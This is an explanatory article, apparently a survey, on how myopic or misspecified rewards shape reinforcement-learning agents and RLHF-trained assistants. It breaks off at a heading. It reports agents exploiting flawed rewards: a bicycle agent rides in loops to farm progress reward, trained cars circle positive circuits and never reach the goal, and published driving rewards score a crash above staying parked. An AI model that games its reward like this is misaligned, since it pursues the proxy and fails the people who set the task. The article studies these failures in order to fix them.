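# Myopic Reward Signals in Learning from Human and Simulated Evaluators

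## Rewards, evaluators and the four places where short-sightedness enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For a game or a simple control problem, a programmer can often define the reward in advance, such as one point for each win. Many other tasks, such as writing a helpful reply to a stranger's question, are hard to reduce to a formula like that. For these tasks, developers use feedback from an evaluator, who may be a person who scores what the agent does or a program that stands in for that person. The feedback is short-sighted, or myopic, when it reflects how behaviour looks at the moment of judging and omits or misjudges its later consequences. An agent that learns from myopic feedback gets better at looking good when it is judged, but its later results can be worse.

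Researchers first studied the problem in simulated control tasks and games, where people trained agents by pressing keys for approval and disapproval. It now matters most for assistants built on large language models, because ratings of single replies shape much of their behavior. Researchers in these two areas use "myopic" for several different defects, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

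### States, actions and returns

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the model as a loop. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and the next state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. For a chat assistant, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and the policy is the language model.

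The agent's aim is to maximise the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards may count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 a late reward counts as much as an early one, and at γ = 0 only the first reward counts. Sutton and Barto call an agent with γ = 0 myopic. How quickly rewards lose weight over time also depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention an earlier system with a γ of 0.99 and steps of five milliseconds. Although 0.99 is close to 1, a reward one second away kept only about 13 per cent of its weight.

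The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that value, which measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do on average. Many training methods use advantages directly, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

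### Who supplies the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a language model on an evaluator's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

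The reward model is a function that predicts how the evaluator would score new behaviour. Developers need it because an agent may require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which clip was better, and assumed that the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 follows from the reward predicted for each:

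$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1} + e^{\hat r_2}}$$

In this formula, r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the sums of predicted reward over the two clips. If one clip's sum is two points higher, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the probabilities fit the choices people made. If those people ignored some consequence, this procedure does not correct the omission.

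The evaluator can be a person, a script or a language model. A scripted evaluator computes its answers from a reward function that the experimenter already knows. In the simplest version that *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes, the script adds up the true reward over each of two clips and picks the clip with the larger sum. A language-model judge reads a reply or a whole conversation and returns a score, so it is popular for subjective tasks that have no quick check of correctness.

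A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from the conversation so far to a probability distribution over the user's next message. In its experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote the user's messages and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored how interactive the conversation was. The simulator's messages need not influence the reward directly. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the simulated user only talks, and a check of the final database or world state decides whether the agent earns a 1 or a 0. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, the simulator is also an evaluator, because it updates the user's emotional state after every reply and those updates serve as the reward for that turn.

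### A clarifying question

When a user asks something ambiguous, an assistant can ask what the user means, or it can guess and answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) give the example of a query whose answer depends on which game the user means by "football".

Let the conversation last two turns, with invented ratings. If the assistant asks, the evaluator gives the question a 2, because it settles nothing yet, and gives the next turn a 5, because the answer now fits. If the assistant answers at once, the evaluator gives the reply a 4, because it looks complete, and gives the next turn a 1, because the guess was wrong and the user has to start again. The returns are:

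- asking: 2 + 5γ
- answering at once: 4 + γ

The two are equal when 4γ = 2, so asking scores higher only when γ is above 0.5. Asking scores 7 against 5 with no discounting, and 2 against 4 when γ = 0.

The advantage used in training shows the same reversal. If an assistant currently asks half the time and answers half the time, the value of the opening state is the average of the two returns, 3 + 3γ, and the advantage of asking is 2γ − 1. At γ = 1 the advantage is +1, so training makes clarifying questions more common. At γ = 0 it is −1, so training eliminates them, even though the ratings are the same.

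The example assumes that the ratings are accurate and that both turns matter equally to the user, so 7 against 5 is the true comparison. Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective, which is what the person wants from the agent, from the learning objective, which is the quantity the algorithm maximises. An agent can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task, and an assistant with γ = 0 that never asks is a small example.

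### Four ways to end up answering at once

Discounting is only one way to lose the second turn. The table keeps the same conversation and introduces a single defect at a time.

| Where the short-sightedness sits | Score for asking | Score for answering at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (γ = 1) | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| The reward depends only on instantaneous features (γ = 1) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
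| The judging window closes after the first reply (γ = 1) | 2 | 4 |
| The evaluator forecasts the whole conversation, badly | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| The learner discounts the future (γ = 0.25) | 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 |

An instantaneous feature is a quantity that one can compute from the current state and action, with no record of the past or the outcome. Suppose a formula gives 4 to any reply containing a complete answer and 2 to any other reply. The clarifying question gets 2 and the answer that follows it gets 4. The hasty answer gets 4, and so does the second attempt after the user complains, because the formula does not include whether the user had to ask twice. Answering at once stays two points ahead at every γ, so making the learner more patient does not help.

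Sutton and Barto describe the same fault in a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces and may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Rewards of this kind are not always harmful. Potential-based shaping, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer also chooses whether to use such rewards. Christiano and colleagues predicted reward from the current observation and action, or from the preceding four observations in Atari games, and noted that the prediction could depend on the whole sequence instead.

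The judging window is the stretch of behaviour that an evaluator sees before giving feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual practice for assistants, in which annotators read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next turn. They suspect that this leads annotators to favour complete but presumptuous answers over questions. In the example, the annotator compares only a 2 with a 4. Checking the discount factor would not reveal the fault. Lambert explains that RLHF implementations usually set γ = 1 in order to treat all the words of one reply as a single action. An episode normally consists of one prompt and one reply, so there is no second turn for γ to apply to.

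A short window does less damage when rewards from later windows count towards earlier actions. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, but their agents maximised the sum of predicted rewards over much longer stretches of play. Adding up the scores of single turns can still miss whether the turns fit together. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an engaging article and receives an introduction and a conclusion that are each good in isolation but do not cohere.

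Poor foresight is an error of judgement in which the evaluator tries to take the future into account but predicts it wrongly. Suppose a rater reads only the first reply and scores how well the whole conversation will go. The rater overlooks the ambiguity, assumes the guess is correct, and expects the second turn to be worth 5 whether the assistant asks or answers. The rater then scores asking at 7, which is accurate, and answering at 9, when its true value is 5. A rater with good foresight would have given 7 and 5 after reading the same replies, so seeing only the first turn does not always make a score short-sighted. Even a rater who sees the whole conversation can miss later effects, since a user may act on advice weeks after it ends. *RLHS* (2025) addresses poor foresight by showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they rate.

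Finally, the learner's own discounting can make it short-sighted even when nothing is wrong with the ratings. A designer might still choose a low γ on purpose. Knox and Stone point out that at γ = 0 the agent can choose actions directly from the reward model's predictions, without planning, which turns a hard reinforcement-learning problem into an ordinary prediction problem. However, the trainer then has to micromanage, because the feedback can convey which action to take in each state but not a more general goal that the agent could pursue in its own way. A designer can also cut the future off after a fixed number of steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) writes the learner's objective with a horizon of h steps, and a horizon of one step is equivalent to γ = 0.

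### Mixing near sight and far sight

None of the four defects implies any of the others. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately pairs a short-sighted learner with a far-sighted evaluator. It splits the reward into an instantaneous part and an approval part, which is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the clarifying-question example, an evaluator with good foresight would score asking as 2 + 5 and answering as 4 + 1, both on the first turn, so a learner with γ = 0 asks even though it gives no weight to the second turn. When annotators judge single replies at face value, ordinary RLHF produces the reverse pairing, a learner with γ = 1 that answers at once.

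So the remedies do not substitute for one another. Raising γ has no effect if training stops at the first reply. Letting the evaluator watch both turns and score them at the end has no effect if γ = 0 and the score arrives with the second reply, because the learner never credits that score to the first reply. Applying all the remedies at once can count the second turn twice. This happens if the evaluator already includes the second turn in the first score and the learner then adds the second turn's rating at γ = 1. In this example, asking still scores higher, 12 to 6, but with other numbers the double counting could favour the wrong reply.

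Rewarding only the final outcome avoids short-sightedness, but it doesn't distinguish the turns that helped from those that didn't. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* describes a training set-up in which every word the agent wrote in a conversation receives the same advantage, so a useful question, a blunder and its later repair all get equal credit. Finding out which turns helped is a good reason to score them separately, but separate scores bring back the risk of short-sightedness.

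The word "myopic" has another use that is easy to confuse with these. Lee and colleagues include a "myopic" scripted evaluator that imitates a person who remembers the ending of a clip best. It discounts backwards from the end of each clip it compares, so earlier moments count for less. This models a defect of memory rather than a failure to anticipate consequences.

### Why the evaluator's identity matters

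With a scripted evaluator, the experimenter decides how far it looks ahead and can check the agent against the true reward. This makes it easy to isolate one defect, but the script alone can't show whether people share it. A human evaluator's short-sightedness is real, but nobody has access to the reward function behind the ratings. Language-model judges and user simulators fall somewhere in between, and their usefulness depends on how closely they match the people they replace. Replacing people with simulated evaluators can change results even in simple settings. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that, on some easy tasks such as simulated locomotion, existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones, and warns that tests on scripted teachers can mislead. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls for tests with real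 human feedback, and cites work in which comparisons between preference-learning algorithms gave different results with simulated teachers than with people.

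## Rewards computed from the present moment

A simple way to build a reward is to measure several things about the current moment, multiply each by a weight and add up the results:

$$r(s,a) = w \cdot \varphi(s,a) = w_1\varphi_1(s,a) + w_2\varphi_2(s,a) + \cdots$$

Each φᵢ is an instantaneous feature of the state s and action a, and its weight wᵢ sets how much it counts. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, wrote rewards of this kind for a simulated fast jet. In one task the jet has to chase another aircraft that flies erratically, and about once a second it receives

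$$r = -\big(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{line-of-sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times \mathbf{1}(\text{altitude} < 50)\big)$$

The last term is 100 when the jet is below a safe altitude and 0 otherwise. In an invented example with a distance of 25, a line-of-sight error of 0.1 and a roll of 0.2, the reward is −7 at a safe altitude and −107 below it, regardless of how the jet got there. Bewley and his co-authors spent several hours adjusting their formulas until the flying looked reasonable, and they admit that other formulas would have been just as defensible.

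Such a formula need not make the agent short-sighted, because the learner can add up rewards over time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward for crossing an intersection that subtracts 0.01 at every step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. A learner that gives enough weight to later rewards has good reason to wait for a gap, since the penalty for waiting is small and the penalty for a collision is large. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and at nearly every step that is −0.01 whether the car is waiting sensibly or rolling into traffic. The project used γ = 0.99 and steps of 200 milliseconds. If the car makes a decision at every step, a success 20 seconds away keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and one a minute away keeps only 5 per cent.

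An instantaneous reward misleads when the policy with the highest return differs from the one the person would choose after seeing the results. Heavy discounting or badly chosen weights can cause this. Even with little discounting and sensible weights, the features may only correlate with success, as captured pieces do in chess. Two histories may also look alike at the present moment even though one deserves a better score or will end better.

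The formula that gave guessing a score of 8 and asking a score of 6 has this last problem, because it doesn't include whether the user had to ask twice. Suppose the designer adds a feature with a weight of −3 that equals 1 when the user is repeating a request. The second attempt now earns 1 instead of 4, so guessing earns 5 in total and asking still earns 6. This works because a chat assistant's state is the whole conversation, which contains the earlier request. In other tasks, the state omits the relevant fact, so no choice of weights can account for it.

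### Shaping without changing the best policy

Designers often add features because a reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. This practice is called reward shaping, and it can easily change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this amount whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

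$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, the agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back if it returns. To see why the addition is safe, add up the bonuses over an episode of T steps, discounting each in the usual way:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \cdots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel in the sum. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. If final states have different non-zero potentials, the remaining terms also depend on where the episode ends, so the best policy can change.

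Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof relies on an assumption about how the environment moves between states, and that later work reached a similar result from weaker assumptions.

The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns, so a safe potential can still be unhelpful. Ng and colleagues suggest basing potentials on the distance to the goal or on subgoals already reached. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version learned only marginally faster. Its reward terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which matters to a designer who would otherwise have to tune every weight.

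### Moving foresight into the reward

One potential does more than preserve the best policy. Let V*(s) be the optimal value of a state, meaning the highest expected return available from it, and set Φ = V*. The shaped reward becomes

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The first two terms are the return from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting V*(s) gives the optimal advantage, A*(s,a), which is how far the action falls short of the best one. If the next state is random, this holds on average over the possible next states. The best action scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0, so a learner with γ = 0 acts optimally by picking the action with the highest immediate reward. The γ in the formula is the task's discount factor and need not match the learner's.

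In the clarifying-question example with γ = 1, the best available return from the opening state is V* = 7. Asking scores 2 + 5 − 7 = 0, and answering at once scores 4 + 1 − 7 = −2. The baseline now comes from the best policy instead of an assistant that asks half the time, but asking still scores 2 points higher.

The difficulty is that V* is the solution to the problem. Anyone who knew it could read off the best action without training an agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate. The learner's patience then matters again. Suppose the designer overlooks the ambiguity and gives the state after a hasty answer a potential of 5, when its true value is 1:

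| Potential and action | First turn | Second turn | Total at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, asking | 2 + 5 − 7 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 |
| Accurate, answering at once | 4 + 1 − 7 = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −2 |
| Too optimistic, asking | 2 + 5 − 7 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 |
| Too optimistic, answering at once | 4 + 5 − 7 = 2 | 1 − 5 = −4 | −2 |

A learner with γ = 1 still prefers asking, because if it answers at once it loses the undeserved bonus on the second turn. A learner with γ = 0 answers at once, because it compares only the immediate rewards, which are 2 for answering and 0 for asking. In this example, it makes the wrong choice once the potential after the hasty answer is more than 2 points too high. Potential-based shaping therefore protects a patient learner from bad estimates, but a learner with γ = 0 needs estimates good enough to rank the actions correctly.

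### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. To help with the riding, they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, where it could collect the progress reward repeatedly without arriving.

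A loop ends where it began, so its net progress is zero. An agent can gain net reward from a loop only if it loses less riding away from the goal than it gains riding towards it. If the agent gets 1 point for each metre of approach and loses nothing for retreating, it gains 10 points on every lap with 10 metres of each. If the designer instead uses minus the distance to the goal as a potential, with γ = 1, the agent loses 10 points on the retreat and the lap's total is zero. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the undiscounted condition as a requirement that the shaping rewards around any closed cycle add up to zero. People who reward an agent with approval can also create loops that give net reward, even without writing a formula.

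More patience would not have cured the bicycle agent. The longer it looked ahead, the more laps it could count.

### Hand-made rewards for driving

In driving, designers are tempted to use instantaneous features because the important result, a safe arrival, may be many minutes away. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the original researchers. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping, with rewards that encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, steer straight, avoid changing lanes or keep away from other vehicles. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

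Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement, but they were confident that eight of the ten publications they studied closely used it. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. One team trained a car for a racing game with a reward for staying near the middle of the track, and reported that the car did not take the best path, partly because it always tried to stay in the centre.

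The reward published with CARLA, an open simulator of city driving, shows how the weights can go wrong as well. The weights that Knox and colleagues list amount to

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

Here Δ means the change since the last step, d is metres travelled along the route, v is speed in kilometres per hour, and c is collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantities s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane. Going from no damage to maximum damage lowers the reward by 0.00002 points, the same as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash reduces the total reward mainly by ending the episode, so the car can't earn any more.

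Because every term in the reward is a change, the terms cancel over time as potentials do. With no discounting, a car that drives fully onto the pavement loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves. The total reward at the end is therefore mostly the distance covered. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not apply here, because it covers additions to a true reward and these changes are the whole reward.

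Knox and colleagues tested rewards like this one by comparing a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher return, including CARLA's. The calculation used no discounting, so the rewards themselves were at fault.

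A second test asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. The break-even point satisfies

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where G is the return for each kind of trip. Knox and colleagues give an example with returns of −5 for parking, 10 for success and −10 for a crash. The break-even p is 0.25, so this reward favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly three trips out of four. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

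The numbers depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The systems were also research systems, so the findings don't describe cars on public roads. But the gap is so large that moderate changes to the assumptions would not close it.

A practical argument for a small collision penalty is that a beginner that crashes often may learn to stay parked, and never improve, if the penalty is too large. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Under the second option, the final objective still uses the full penalty.

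Even with better weights, the designer must still decide how much progress is worth. Suppose one service always drops passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50 per cent progress, so a reward proportional to distance gives them the same average score, although most commuters would much prefer the second service. To distinguish between them, the reward must depend on where the trip ends. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that research on autonomous driving still paid too little attention to reward design.

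### Learned rewards and by-products of success

When a reward model is fitted to data, the designer doesn't have to choose its features, but the model can learn features that merely accompany success. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained their models on unusually good data, the true reward for each step, recorded while an expert policy played. In one small grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. Covering the block hid it from view, so the absence of a visible goal block predicted the reward as well as the agent reaching the goal did.

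The researchers tested which rule the model had learned by feeding it made-up scenes. The model predicted a reward close to 1 when the goal block was removed, although the right answer was 0. It predicted about 0 when there were two goal blocks, even though the agent had reached one of them. With many blocks, the prediction fell below zero. In the Atari game Seaquest, another model relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. A model for Breakout relied more on the ball, because that game updates its score one step too late to be useful.

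Although the reward model had learned the wrong rule, agents trained on it in the grid world did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals where the model's predictions were far off. In Seaquest, a policy trained after the researchers removed the score display also performed fairly well, despite much noisier rewards. A reward model can be wrong about individual moments and still train a good agent because many different reward functions have the same best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the potential-based result to describe the full set of changes that preserve that policy.

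Michaud and his co-authors describe how the grid-world model could fail badly. If the world contained an object that deleted every goal block, the agent would earn the most reward by going to it and would never reach a goal. They did not run this case, so their experiments show that the model learned the wrong rule but not how often such rules cause trouble.

### Judgements that depend on history

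The current state sometimes lacks information that the evaluator's judgment depends on. In one task from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022), an agent earns reward for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The state records only the agent's position. At the same spot in the treasure zone, an agent with the key earns 1 and an agent without it earns 0, so a reward function that depends only on position can't be right for both.

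Early and colleagues replace r(s,a) with a reward that also depends on a memory, h, which the model updates at every step:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

G is the evaluator's score for the whole trajectory, and δ is the rule that updates the memory. For the key task, one bit of memory is enough. The training data contain only trajectories and their total scores, not h or the rewards for individual steps. Training adjusts both R and δ until the predicted rewards add up to those totals.

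The researchers compared a model without memory with three that used a recurrent neural network to carry information forward. On the key task, the memoryless model had a mean squared error of 7.764 in predicting total scores. The memory model that performed best on average across the tasks had an error of 0.391. A simpler memory model did slightly better on totals, at 0.360, but its error on the rewards for single steps was 0.010, compared with 0.001 for the best average performer. The agent learns from the rewards for single steps, and predicting the total accurately doesn't guarantee that the model assigns those rewards to the right steps.

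The agent also needs the memory, because without a record of whether it has the key, it can't reliably choose between heading for the key and heading for the treasure, even when its rewards are correct. Early and colleagues therefore added the model's memory to what the agent observed. Agents that received the true reward but no record of the past did poorly, while agents trained with the best memory model did nearly as well as those given both the true reward and the true hidden information.

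In a harder task, a spacecraft had to land, spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the best memory model reliably learned to hover. They also beat agents that received the true reward and an exact count of the steps on the pad. The researchers suggest that the learned memory was easier for the agents to use than the raw count.

All the labels in these experiments came from scripted evaluators. The models were fairly robust to random label swaps. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the best memory model did as badly as the memoryless one did with clean labels. But random swaps are a limited imitation of human error. The scripts also gave an exact total for every trajectory, whereas people find it easier to say which of two clips is better. Later preference models with memory learn from such comparisons.

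With human labels, the memory could also pick up habits of judgement unrelated to the task. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending, which is called the peak-end rule. Early and colleagues imagine a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. A model with memory could learn that one spectacular day and a pleasant last evening raise the rating more than a week of steady enjoyment. The agent could then spend the budget on that day and evening, and Early and colleagues leave open whether it should.

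## Human approval of single actions

A person can watch an agent at work and press one key for "good" and another for "bad", instead of writing a formula or scoring a finished trajectory. Researchers usually call this person the trainer. The learning program receives each press as a number, typically +1 or −1, but the number does not show what the trainer meant. The press could be a reward in the textbook sense, which the agent should collect as often as it can. It could also be a judgment of whether the last action was right, which already takes into account where the action leads. If the learning program adds up these judgments, it can count later consequences twice, as in the clarifying-question example.

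*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a dog whose owner wants it to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. The owner gives the dog a biscuit for every step along the path towards the door. The dog learns the route if it takes each biscuit as a sign that it did the right thing, but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it keeps stepping back, which earns no biscuit, and then forward for another one, and never goes inside.

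### How TAMER learns from key presses

TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone developed before their study of discounting, treats feedback as a verdict. It works in three steps.

People react late, so the first step is to decide which action a key press refers to. In one experiment, Knox and Stone assumed that a press referred to some moment between 0.4 and 0.15 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Suppose the agent switched from one action to another 0.25 seconds before the press. The old action fills 60 per cent of the window and the new one 40 per cent, so a press worth +1 adds 0.6 to the old action's score and 0.4 to the new one's. Several quick presses add up, so the trainer can express strong approval with a single key.

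TAMER then fits a reward model, R̂_H(s,a), to these scores by supervised learning, so it can also predict feedback in states the agent has not visited. Knox and Stone recommend giving recent examples more weight because they expect a trainer's standards to change during a session.

Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback:

$$a = \arg\max_a \hat R_H(s,a)$$

This is the same as setting γ = 0, so the agent needs no knowledge of how its actions change the world. If the trainer's judgments already account for an action's long-term effects, choosing greedily is enough to act well, just as an agent with γ = 0 acts optimally on rewards equal to the optimal advantage. But the agent also copies any mistakes the trainer makes about those effects.

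Other researchers had treated human feedback as ordinary reward but discounted it heavily. With programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9, but Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75 for a simulated cooking task, as did Suay and Chernova for a robot, and Isbell and colleagues used 0.7 for an agent in an online chat world. Two robot projects, by Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues and by León and colleagues, used 0.9. Pilarski and colleagues used 0.99, but their time steps lasted only five milliseconds, so the discount was still steep in real time. Knox and Stone first pointed out the pattern, and they had to write to other researchers to learn three of the values. They suspected that the low discount factors compensated for a habit of human trainers.

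### Why praise can keep an agent from its goal

People tend to praise more than they punish. In Thomaz and Breazeal's experiment, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Over the whole experiment, 69.8 per cent of the feedback was positive. Knox and Stone examined the reward given by 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or a driving task called mountain car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive than negative reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

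This generosity creates what Knox and Stone call the positive circuits problem for an agent that adds up feedback. A circuit is any sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started. If the feedback around a circuit adds up to more than zero, the agent can repeat the circuit for unlimited reward. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward, so at γ = 1 no finite bonus at the goal can outweigh the reward from the circuit. The bicycle agent that rode in loops had the same problem, but its reward came from a faulty formula rather than from human feedback.

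The problem remains when γ is slightly below 1. Knox and Stone give the example of a circuit that earns 0.5 per step on average at γ = 0.99:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

The dog's biscuits produce such a circuit. Suppose the dog is one step from the door and earns one biscuit for each step towards the house and none for each step back. Stepping back and forth forever earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which has a discounted value of γ/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this is 49.7, so the owner would have to give about 50 biscuits at the door to get the dog inside. A lower discount factor reduces the number needed. At γ = 0.7 the circuit is worth only 1.4, so two biscuits are enough, and at γ = 0 it is worth nothing, so one is enough.

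### Raising the discount factor

Knox and Stone first tested this explanation on mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must drive back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. They took 19 reward models from an earlier TAMER study, each fitted to one person's feedback, and used them to train new agents at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

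At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible final performance, with the car failing to reach the top in the time allowed. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The agents were still learning, since for every model they collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. At γ = 1, they often drove well early in training and then got worse. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and each was going round in a circuit.

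The original trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, however, and might have given different feedback to a more patient learner. The second experiment therefore used live training. The agent had to find its way through a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves and each move lasted about 0.8 seconds. It used a new algorithm called VI-TAMER, which keeps the first two steps of TAMER but replaces the greedy choice with planning. VI-TAMER repeatedly updates the value of every state:

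$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat R_H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the agent knows these probabilities in advance. The program updated all 30 states about 40 times per move, so the agent nearly always acted optimally for the latest reward model. Any failure to reach the goal was therefore due to the objective it was maximising rather than to poor planning.

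Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five discount factors (γ) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to teach a cartoon robot to find water as fast as possible. After the researchers removed unusable sessions, 10 trainers remained at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

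Robots with higher discount factors did worse. Compared with γ = 0, significantly fewer reached the water all five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference at γ = 0.7 could easily have been chance (p = 0.44). Because the groups were small, the experiment shows the direction of the effect more reliably than the value of γ at which it begins.

Of the 42 reward models that the trainers produced, 35 (83.3 per cent) contained at least one positive circuit, so those robots would have avoided the water forever if they had maximised their return at γ = 1. A preview earlier in the same article gives the figure as 86.6 per cent. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7 per cent, which matches the share of trainers who gave more positive than negative reward. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the first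 report of the experiment, also gives 35 out of 42.

The trainers adapted to some extent. At γ = 0 all of them gave more praise than punishment, while at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer of a γ = 0.9 robot noticed that it hardly reacted to the reward key and responded only to punishment. But half of the trainers who mostly punished still left a positive circuit somewhere in the grid. Within each group, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any robot that did.

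A trainer could avoid positive circuits by giving only negative feedback, so that the agent hurries to end the episode. Knox and Stone rejected this as a general solution because some episodes end in failure. For example, an agent that can end the punishment by driving into a pit will do so if the pit is closer than the goal.

### Letting the task continue

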